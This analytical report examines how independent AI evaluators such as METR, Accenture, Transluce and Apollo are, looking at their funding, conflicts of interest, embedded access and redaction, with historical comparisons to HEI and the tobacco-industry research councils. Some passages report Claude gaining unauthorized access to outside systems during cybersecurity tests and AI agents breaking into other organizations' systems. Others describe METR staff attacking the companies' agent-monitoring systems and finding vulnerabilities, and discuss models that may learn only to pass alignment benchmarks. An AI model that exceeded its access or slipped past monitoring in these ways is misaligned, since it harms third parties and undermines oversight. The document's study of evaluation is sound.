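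Small conflicts also add up. If eight people assess Anthropic and each has one friend there, a reader might dismiss any one friendship but not all eight. Somebody therefore has to apply the test to the whole team, and to METR itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR as acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosted some of those companies' staff.

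Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This is a good suggestion because the firm's staff would be outsiders. Gyges also calls METR complicit in a lie about how independent it is. This goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of social and financial ties that METR had partly disclosed itself.

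### PauseAI UK's case for anonymous gifts

PauseAI UK would prefer to publish all its donations, but says much of the money available to it comes only on condition that the donor's name is kept from the public. Some of these donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation from their employers. Others support political candidates and worry that campaign groups funded by AI companies would attack them.

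The group also takes the opposite suspicion seriously. A secret donor might own shares in one AI company and want protests against its competitor, or might have bet that AI stocks will fall. A donor who expects those stocks to rise might welcome a campaign about how powerful AI is becoming.

PauseAI UK decided to learn who its larger donors are and keep their names from the public. If the group didn't know who its donors were, it couldn't do them favors, but outsiders could not verify that it really didn't know, and the board could not verify that the director didn't. The group might also break the law by taking money from someone under sanctions.

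For gifts above £1,000, it collects the donor's name, email address and country, and checks for sanctions, political positions and notoriety. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether the donor will remain solvent after the gift. The solvency question is sensible after FTX, but it might not have caught Sam Bankman-Fried, who would presumably have answered yes. The lower threshold is meant to stop donors from splitting a large gift into small ones, but a donor could still give £10,450 in eleven gifts of £950 without triggering either set of checks.

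The board then decides whether to accept the money. A donor with a large stake in AI can still give, but the gift must be unrestricted, and PauseAI UK will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. Returning the money may be hard once it has been spent on someone's salary. The board has four members, three of whom have never been paid by PauseAI. The fourth is the director, Joseph Miller, who needs the money to hire staff and should probably not vote on it.

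PauseAI UK applies the same checks to people who advise donors, because an influential adviser can direct other people's money. MIT and Harvard had no such rule when Jeffrey Epstein helped arrange gifts from Leon Black.

Miller admits that the arrangement has drawbacks. The group wants a pause to seem like common sense, which makes it embarrassing that its own donors won't support it openly. The group also can't say who has not given, because people could then identify the donors by elimination.

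This policy is reasonable for a campaign, because people can judge its arguments for themselves, but it would not suit an evaluator that asks readers to trust its account of confidential evidence. Even a campaign could disclose more without naming anyone. For example, it could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest anonymous donor and the number of anonymous donors with large stakes in AI companies.

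### AEF-1's conditions

Readers comparing evaluators currently have to learn a different set of rules for each one, and AEF-1 offers a common set. Transluce's *Governance* states that the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on December 4, 2025. SecureBio helped write it and has adopted it. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules by which readers are supposed to judge them, which is common in young professions but gives outsiders a reason to read the wording closely.

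The standard covers access to models, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. Three of its conditions deal most directly with independence:

- The company whose system is under evaluation did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- The evaluator publishes and implements a conflict of interest policy (section 2.3).
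- The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4).

A checklist turns these conditions into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors. METR published its answers with the *Frontier Risk Report*. Because AEF-1 handles many ties through disclosure, an evaluator with serious conflicts may be able to comply just by disclosing them.

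### Gaps in the checklist

After Bak-Coleman's first article on the Forum's members, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. On December 3, 2026, he published a second article criticizing the standard. He complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one page for the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI. The length is a minor fault, and the narrow range of references matters more because medicine and accounting have spent decades finding loopholes in rules like these.

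Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the employment question. Someone who left OpenAI on Friday could start evaluating its models on Monday and truthfully answer that they did not work there. Someone who had just finished consulting for OpenAI or had a job offer from it could give the same answer, as could the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*. That report covered OpenAI, but its checklist does not mention Cunningham's old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later coauthored a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model on which Hewitt is also a listed contributor.

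Neither case is evidence of a biased finding, and former employees often know best where to look for problems. But readers should know about such ties, and journals such as *PNAS* require authors to disclose ties from the past few years.

Bak-Coleman is right about the question but somewhat unfair to the standard as a whole. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one. An evaluator who didn't disclose it would arguably violate that section, even after answering every specific question truthfully. Still, busy people tend to answer only what they are asked. The Forum could ask about employment, consulting and job discussions over the past four years, and end with an open question about anything else that might reduce a reader's trust.

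Control by a competitor is a simpler drafting problem. Section 2.2 rules out control only by the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that reports on Anthropic without violating the rule. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI owned in it, as Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's investment if Anthropic still holds it. Adding "or its competitors" to section 2.2 would also rule out control by a competitor.

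When American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology panels write medical guidelines, a panelist with a tie to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could adopt a similar rule for individuals, letting an expert with a conflict of interest explain how a system works while others write the conclusions. The rule would not help if the evaluator itself belonged to a competitor.

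Bak-Coleman illustrates family ties with a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. METR's test would catch it immediately, because hardly anyone would trust the brother's report after hearing the story. This is a good argument for combining a checklist, which makes evaluators answer the same questions every time, with a general test, which covers situations that nobody foresaw when writing the checklist.

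Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the influence of future access. This is true of any standard that binds only evaluators. An evaluator can promise to report honestly, but only the company or a government can guarantee it future access. AEF-1 could at least require evaluators to disclose whether they were negotiating further access when they wrote a report.

His remaining objection is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The ownership question he describes is about a competitor's shares in the evaluator, not a donor's shares in the company under evaluation. An evaluator might disclose a donor's shares under the general condition in section 2.4, but it would have to ask about them first. PauseAI UK's questions show that even a small organization can do that.

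### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on September 18, 2026, sets out what the Forum wants from AI companies that let evaluators work inside them. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Some of them would benefit if companies invited in more evaluators, though many others are academics with no evaluation business.

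The signatories want embedded evaluators to be independent of *all* frontier AI companies. They say no such company should own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. This is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1 because it would rule out ownership by a competitor of the company being evaluated. A minority investment might still be acceptable, since a small shareholder neither owns nor governs a firm. The signatories also don't define "significant" business. A $500,000 consulting contract would be trivial for Accenture but could be a large part of a small nonprofit's income.

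The letter calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. It does not rule out fees for the evaluation itself. It is less clear about access. A company that ended an evaluator's access early because of a critical report would surely be retaliating, but a company that let a one-year agreement expire could give many innocent reasons.

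According to the letter, each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This would make it harder for the company to pick the most favorable evaluator, provided that it cannot choose several lenient ones. The evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's senior risk staff, except to customers' sensitive data. They should be able to use the same systems and offices and speak privately with employees.

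They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings. The company could remove information only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The AI Evaluator Forum says the list is incomplete and wants conditions like these to become enforceable. For now, a company that ignored the letter would face criticism at most.

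### The cost of refusing company money

Strict funding rules make hiring harder for evaluators, who recruit from the same small group of people as the AI companies. In a fundraising post, METR founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained those models. To assess these arguments, she explained, METR needed researchers who might otherwise work at the companies, where pay was "skyrocketing." She described hiring as the main constraint on METR's research and said that fundraising partly limited hiring.

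METR wanted $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. That would pay for about 12 researchers at $400,000 a year each, but only five if competition raised the cost to $1 million. These salaries are illustrative, but they show how rising pay at AI companies can shrink an evaluator even if its donors give as much as before.

When Barnes wrote the post, METR was still open to gifts from AI company staff other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since ruled out all gifts from frontier company employees. The old limit was too loose, since an organization that gets 45 percent of its money from these employees would find it hard to risk offending them. The new rule avoids this problem but could be costly. Under it, Transluce would have had to replace the 38 percent of its 2025 revenue that came from OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

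Refusing money is much easier for an organization with savings. Part of Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI serves as an endowment, and FLI did only limited fundraising in 2025 because it could draw on its reserves. FLI is therefore a poor model for a new evaluator without reserves. An evaluator that wants to refuse company money might do better to ask one large donor for an endowment than for ten annual grants, since a donor cannot threaten to withhold money it has already given.

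Raising money from independent donors can also discourage other donors. A reader of METR's post praised its work but tentatively advised individual effective altruists to give elsewhere. The reader took METR's grant from The Audacious Project as a sign that METR could raise money from people who would otherwise spend it less usefully.

Refusing free tokens would be even harder. Gyges argues that a dishonest METR could sell its tokens for many millions of dollars, so accepting them is not so different from accepting cash. But if METR bought the tokens, its donors' money would go to the companies it evaluates. A philanthropic or government fund could pay for them, so that the companies would no longer be doing METR a favor, but this would leave less money for researchers.

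An understaffed evaluator can miss a hazard, just as a biased one can. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Avoiding payments from the company under evaluation is probably worth some loss of thoroughness, because readers have no other way to rule out financial pressure. The case for refusing every gift from a company employee is weaker, because a junior engineer who gives $500 has little influence over METR. A low cap on such gifts might protect it almost as well as a ban.

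### Rules that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check compliance with some published rules more easily than others. SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding for the work, so readers can look for the disclosure in each report. People would also notice if Transluce failed to publish its revenue shares for 2026. But nobody outside Apollo can tell whether an employee who owns shares in a company stayed out of that company's evaluation, and nobody outside METR can tell how often staff apply its test or what they decide.

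Better-worded disclosure rules won't guarantee compliance. Bak-Coleman recommends the rules scientific journals use, but his study of social media research found that many authors had not disclosed industry ties despite such rules. In the cases he cites against AEF-1, however, evaluators seem to have answered the employment question accurately, and the problem was the question itself.

An accurate donor list can still omit the original source of the money. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the program. METR's public list names neither RAND nor Coefficient, although it refers to "many others." Gyges suspects that Coefficient always intended the money for METR but admits having no proof.

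Independent accountants audit FLI's financial statements every year. Such an audit checks the figures but would not normally establish whether the organization followed its own gift policy. An evaluator could pay an accounting firm to check this too by comparing a random sample of gifts and staff declarations with the written rules. It could also publish how many gifts it refused and how many people it recused each year. Because the field has so many personal ties, an evaluator that reported no recusals would need to explain why.

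Governments may do some of this checking. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan by its AI Office to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026 and published a report that October. The office wants evaluators to be free of financial, managerial or operational influence from the company whose model they test. Scores could be more informative than yes-or-no answers, and evaluators would no longer be the only judges of their own conflicts. The AI Office also has a conflict to manage, because METR, one of the evaluators it might score, works for it under contract.

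## Evaluators inside AI companies: payment, access and redaction

Embedding evaluators inside AI companies, where they would work almost as employees do, became a serious proposal in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems in several incidents. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how these incidents and the speed of AI progress persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. Outsiders would find it hard to check a promise to slow down, because testing a finished model reveals little about how quickly the next one is coming.

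In a September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier AI company give ongoing access to a team from an outside organization such as METR. The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

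The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, seems to require less. As Anthropic describes the pledge on outside evaluators, companies could keep it without letting anyone work inside. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). With so little time, a company will probably choose its own auditor and pay it directly, the same arrangement that led to unreliable pollution audits of plants in Gujarat.

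### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has given them company hardware and office space.

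METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it uses free tokens from AI companies for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It would be reasonable for METR to accept free tokens for evaluating Anthropic and buy tokens for its other work. It can probably afford to. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 177 researcher-years at $400,000 each, before any other costs.

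Anthropic therefore has little financial leverage over METR, but it still controls what METR can see. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criteria, but its operational independence is doubtful because it could not do its most valuable work on Anthropic without Anthropic's permission.

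Accenture, a much larger organization, could easily survive losing its access, but it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly.

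If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, the $200 million a year would be well under 1 percent of Accenture's revenue. That would meet the limit of 10 or 15 percent used in other auditing professions. But that limit covers only the client's own payments, and Accenture also makes money by selling other companies help with Claude. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

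If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for a task Accenture had been recommending it for, publishing the finding would hurt Accenture's own sales, and its clients would want to know why it had recommended Claude. An auditor that sells tax advice to a client doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't also sell the client's product. The studies that found little harm from auditors' consulting work are therefore little reassurance here. Because Accenture's clients will complain if Claude is unsafe, Accenture has an incentive to find problems and tell Anthropic about them, but less incentive to tell the public.

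Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of the Claude business and making sure nobody in that business decides their pay or promotion. It could also publish how much it earns from work connected with Claude. Even then, I would not want Accenture to be the only evaluator judging whether a Claude model is safe to release.

When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, nor any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. A company can reduce its influence over a paid evaluator without waiting for a pooled fund, for example by committing several years of fees in advance or letting somebody else pick the evaluator.

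### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's embedded evaluators are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their financial ties are quite different. Apollo charges for its evaluations, so it could lose a contract, whereas METR takes no company money and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by early November.

Most of the money that Transluce received from AI company staff in 2025 came from Anthropic employees. Transluce's independence policy requires it to disclose, alongside its findings on a system, any funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. Its reports on OpenAI should therefore mention the donations from Anthropic employees. Donors count as employees under the policy only if they worked for the company when they gave, so a former Anthropic engineer with a large shareholding would not count.

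Goodfire has the most awkward tie, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and may still own part of it. A harsh report on OpenAI could please Anthropic, but Goodfire presumably also wants to keep working with OpenAI, so any bias could go either way.

The investment also creates a confidentiality risk. Goodfire's staff may learn about unreleased OpenAI models, and startups often give their investors regular updates. OpenAI presumably insisted on confidentiality before giving them access. Still, Anthropic could remove most of the concern by selling its shares or giving up any right to vote or receive information. If it does neither, Goodfire should state the size of the stake in every report, because a 1 percent stake would matter much less than a 20 percent stake.

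This variety has some advantage. If four evaluators with different financial ties separately reached the same conclusion about an OpenAI model, a critic would struggle to attribute their agreement to money. But all four need OpenAI's permission to see its systems, and at least two have a personal connection. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce.

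METR has also done similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, it published a project in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities. Two tests are too few to show whether METR treats the companies equally, particularly since the OpenAI test had twice as many testers. If METR repeated the tests at both companies with the same methods and team size, outsiders could check for favoritism fairly directly.

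### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk claims four times between March and November 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that a report on the dangers of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review, an updated one and a description of the differences.

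Publishing both versions is a good habit because readers can see whether METR softened its assessment in response to better evidence from Anthropic or for no apparent reason. They still can't see changes METR made before publishing the first version.

The October review was a harder test, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect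 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor edits after the company's feedback and changed no conclusions. METR's review appeared on October 20, a month before Anthropic's stock market listing, when bad publicity would have been especially unwelcome. This counts in favor of both METR and Anthropic. Still, a veto would have hurt Anthropic, because METR had reviewed its earlier reports and people would have noticed a missing review.

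The review also took METR fairly little work. Its staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the access that the company announced on October 15. They could call the report's argument weak, but they could not look for facts that the report omitted.

### What eleven weeks at Anthropic produced

METR had much deeper access for its assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project began on August 12 and ended on October 29, and that METR's team put in the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. That is about 28 person-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. It used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyze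 data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. According to the report, Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

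That reason is believable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be very useful to OpenAI and might speed up the whole industry when many people want it to slow down. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any fact about Anthropic's research, including an embarrassing one, and outsiders can't tell which facts it was used to withhold here. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

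Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when it had a veto, but redacted a lot two weeks later, most likely because METR had seen far more in its second project. An evaluator that works inside a company for eleven weeks learns many more secrets than one that reads only a risk report. Deeper access should make an evaluator's conclusions more accurate, but it can also make them harder for readers to check. Press coverage of the October announcement correctly emphasized that Anthropic couldn't block METR's conclusions, but left out how much of the supporting evidence Anthropic could remove.

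METR's main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR settled on about 2 rather than 1.4, presumably partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert who saw it might have chosen a different one.

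Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September. There are not yet settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies may report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Financial auditors can keep a client's records confidential because people broadly agree on what those records should look like. AI evaluators don't yet have such an agreement, so other experts need to see and debate their evidence.

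A second reader, such as another evaluator or a government institute, could see the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions make it misleading. Anthropic could also agree to release most of the evidence after a year or two, when it would be much less useful to competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for such time limits.

### What METR could see that the public could not

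METR's access has already corrected one misleading impression. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version included more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

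Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. An outsider could not have raised the objection, because it depended on comparing the two versions. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have had an easy excuse to let the matter go.

METR made a more serious criticism the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold to decide when to take more care, so an evaluator that disputes whether a model has reached it is challenging one of the company's safety decisions.

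Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing material for METR.

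### An evaluator in job talks

METR also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. The prospect of a job offer gives an evaluator the same incentive to please the company as an auditor hoping for another contract, and the money may matter more to the evaluator. If Anthropic paid an evaluator $500,000 a year more than METR does, the evaluator would earn an extra $2 million over four years. METR's refusal of donations from Anthropic's staff doesn't address this incentive.

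Disclosing the talks was right, but readers can't easily tell how much to discount a report because one of several contributors was looking for a job. By METR's own test, most reasonable people would probably trust the assessment somewhat less. A stricter rule would require evaluators to report such talks as soon as they begin and stop working on that company until they end. METR could also make staff wait a year before joining a company they had just evaluated. Such rules would be unpopular with staff and could make it harder to hire people with rare skills, which is a real drawback for an organization of about 35 people. I think the rules are still justified for the few people who write the conclusions.

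### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* on September 16, before METR's October and November reports, and answered with an unqualified no. Gyges bases part of the argument on personal and financial ties. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR staff used to hold important positions at Coefficient.

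METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate a month before the company's listing, which is hard to explain if these ties made METR protective of Anthropic. The reports are better evidence about METR's behavior than a diagram of who knows whom. They don't fully rebut Gyges's argument, because METR agreed in March, October and November that the risk was low. A friendly evaluator might criticize Anthropic's arguments freely but avoid the one conclusion that could force the company to stop selling a model. METR may also have been right about the risk, and outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell.

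Gyges's complaint about staffing is more convincing, because two and a half people can't watch a company of thousands. Suppose 2 percent of Anthropic's staff know about a serious problem and METR interviews 15 employees at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about it is only 26 percent. METR can do better by choosing people who work on the right things, but only if it already has some idea of where to look. Its $71 million should allow it to hire more people. Accenture already has plenty of people, but it has fewer reasons to be blunt.

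The argument about authority is the strongest, and nothing METR has published refutes it. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of supervision. METR's staff are guests who know that Anthropic could send them away if they "don't play nice," as Gyges puts it. They can publish a criticism, but they can't delay a release or impose a fine. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have given a real auditor enforceable contractual powers beyond the right to publish. The industries that societies normally allow to regulate themselves, such as film and video games with their age ratings, don't describe their products as a threat to human survival.

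METR has shown that it can tell the public when Anthropic's arguments are poor, which is useful, but it has no power to make Anthropic act on the criticism. The arrangement is therefore less of a check than Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggested.

So far Anthropic has not punished METR for criticism. It gave METR much greater access in the months after the critical May review, when it could have let the relationship lapse. In the repeat-business model, this makes an honest report less risky for METR than a skeptic would have assumed. But Anthropic had strong reasons to be generous in the autumn of 2026. It had just promised to embed evaluators, the White House wanted outside auditors, and investors were about to scrutinize the company. METR's access may be less secure when fewer people are paying attention. Anthropic could make it more secure by promising six months' notice before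 ending it and by letting METR publish the reasons.

### What criticism can hide

A critical report is some evidence of independence because an evaluator that cared only about its access would be less likely to publish one. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish a review as critical as the October one 60 percent of the time, and an evaluator protecting its access would do so 20 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought METR was equally likely to be either kind should now be 75 percent confident that it is independent. But an evaluator protecting its access may include some criticism to look credible. If it would publish such a review 45 percent of the time, the reader should be only 57 percent confident.

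Readers also see only the final wording. An evaluator might draft a sentence saying that a company's monitoring would probably miss deliberate sabotage, then publish one saying that the monitoring "has room for improvement." Readers who had not seen the draft would still take the milder criticism as a sign of independence. METR left unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report*, and nobody outside METR knows whether it did the same in its autumn reports on Anthropic.

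Evaluators could make softened criticism easier to detect by giving a trusted outsider a dated copy of each draft before the company reads it. The outsider would later compare the draft with the published report and say whether any important criticism had disappeared. This would reveal changes made under pressure from the company, but it would miss cases where the evaluator softened the draft in advance, as people who want to be invited back often do without noticing.

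Problems that nobody examined are even harder to detect, because no draft mentions them. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a whole set of transcripts even though the company was trying to find them, and an evaluator that receives only the transcripts a company chooses to hand over could miss much more. Embedded evaluators should therefore have a complete index of what exists and choose for themselves what to read. They could then publish a list of the systems and teams they did not examine, with the reason for each, so that readers don't assume those systems and teams had no problems.

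## The record of funding arrangements that separate payer from evaluator

Anthropic, which is paying Accenture to evaluate its models, thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund such work. Other industries have used both for decades, and some have added compulsory levies or refused company money. The best test of these arrangements is what happened when a finding hurt its funders.

### The Health Effects Institute

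In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution and takes no policy positions. EPA has typically paid half its costs, and vehicle and engine makers have paid the other half, according to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, chaired its independent board for the first 21 years. One committee chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary with each report.

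The sponsors do influence which topics HEI studies. According to a copy of EPA's latest grant in HigherGov, a database of government awards, HEI's main objective is to fund research on needs that its public and private sponsors identify in a five-year plan. Carmakers therefore help choose the questions, but they don't choose the researchers or approve the conclusions.

HEI's hardest test began in 1997, when EPA used two studies to justify new limits on fine particles, pollution small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The other study, which used American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found a 17 percent difference. Members of Congress and industry wanted to examine the raw data, but the researchers had promised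 participants confidentiality. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* attributes some of this scrutiny to what the findings would cost power plants. The findings also went against the interests of the engine makers that helped fund HEI.

Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organize a reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. HEI appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited a sample of the records, repeated the original calculations, and then tried many other statistical methods. It estimated the differences in death rates at 28 and 18 percent, slightly higher than the original figures.

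The team also found that the link between particles and deaths in the Six Cities data weakened substantially when they accounted for falling pollution over the years. In the Cancer Society data, the link weakened when they included sulfur dioxide. HEI put both results in its summary, where EPA's critics could easily find them.

This was a real test of HEI's independence, but the result was unwelcome to only one of its main payers, since it helped EPA. A later result was unwelcome to EPA. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem with the statistical model behind a large HEI-funded study of daily deaths, and HEI published revised analyses that roughly halved the estimated effect of particles. Both sides kept paying after HEI published findings they didn't welcome. In 2009, HEI published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants that again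 confirmed the danger (DieselNet, *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution*, 2009).

The reanalysis did not satisfy everyone. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News commentary, objected that the Cancer Society's volunteers had collected the data from their own friends, family and neighbors, and that heavy exercisers seemed to die at the same rate as people who didn't exercise at all. Having an independent team check a study's calculations does not improve the data the study collected.

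### The tobacco industry's research bodies

Cigarette makers also pooled money from several companies, so pooling does not explain HEI's success. In 1954 most of the large American cigarette makers set up a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to investigate whether smoking was harmful. It had a scientific advisory board and gave many grants to respectable university researchers. Much of their work was on the general biology of cancer, which let the industry keep saying more research was needed.

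The council also funded some "special projects" that industry lawyers chose without the advisory board, often to produce witnesses or evidence for court cases. These projects served the companies' needs, while the ordinary grants made the council look scientific. When Freddy Homburger, a researcher with a council contract, found that smoke caused cancer in hamsters, the council pressed for milder wording. Homburger later testified that its representatives had threatened to cut off future funding.

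The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies founded in 1988, had a similar design. Outside scientists reviewed some of its projects, but company executives could approve others directly. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* reports that in the 1990s the center funded research that played down the harm of secondhand smoke to people in inner-city housing.

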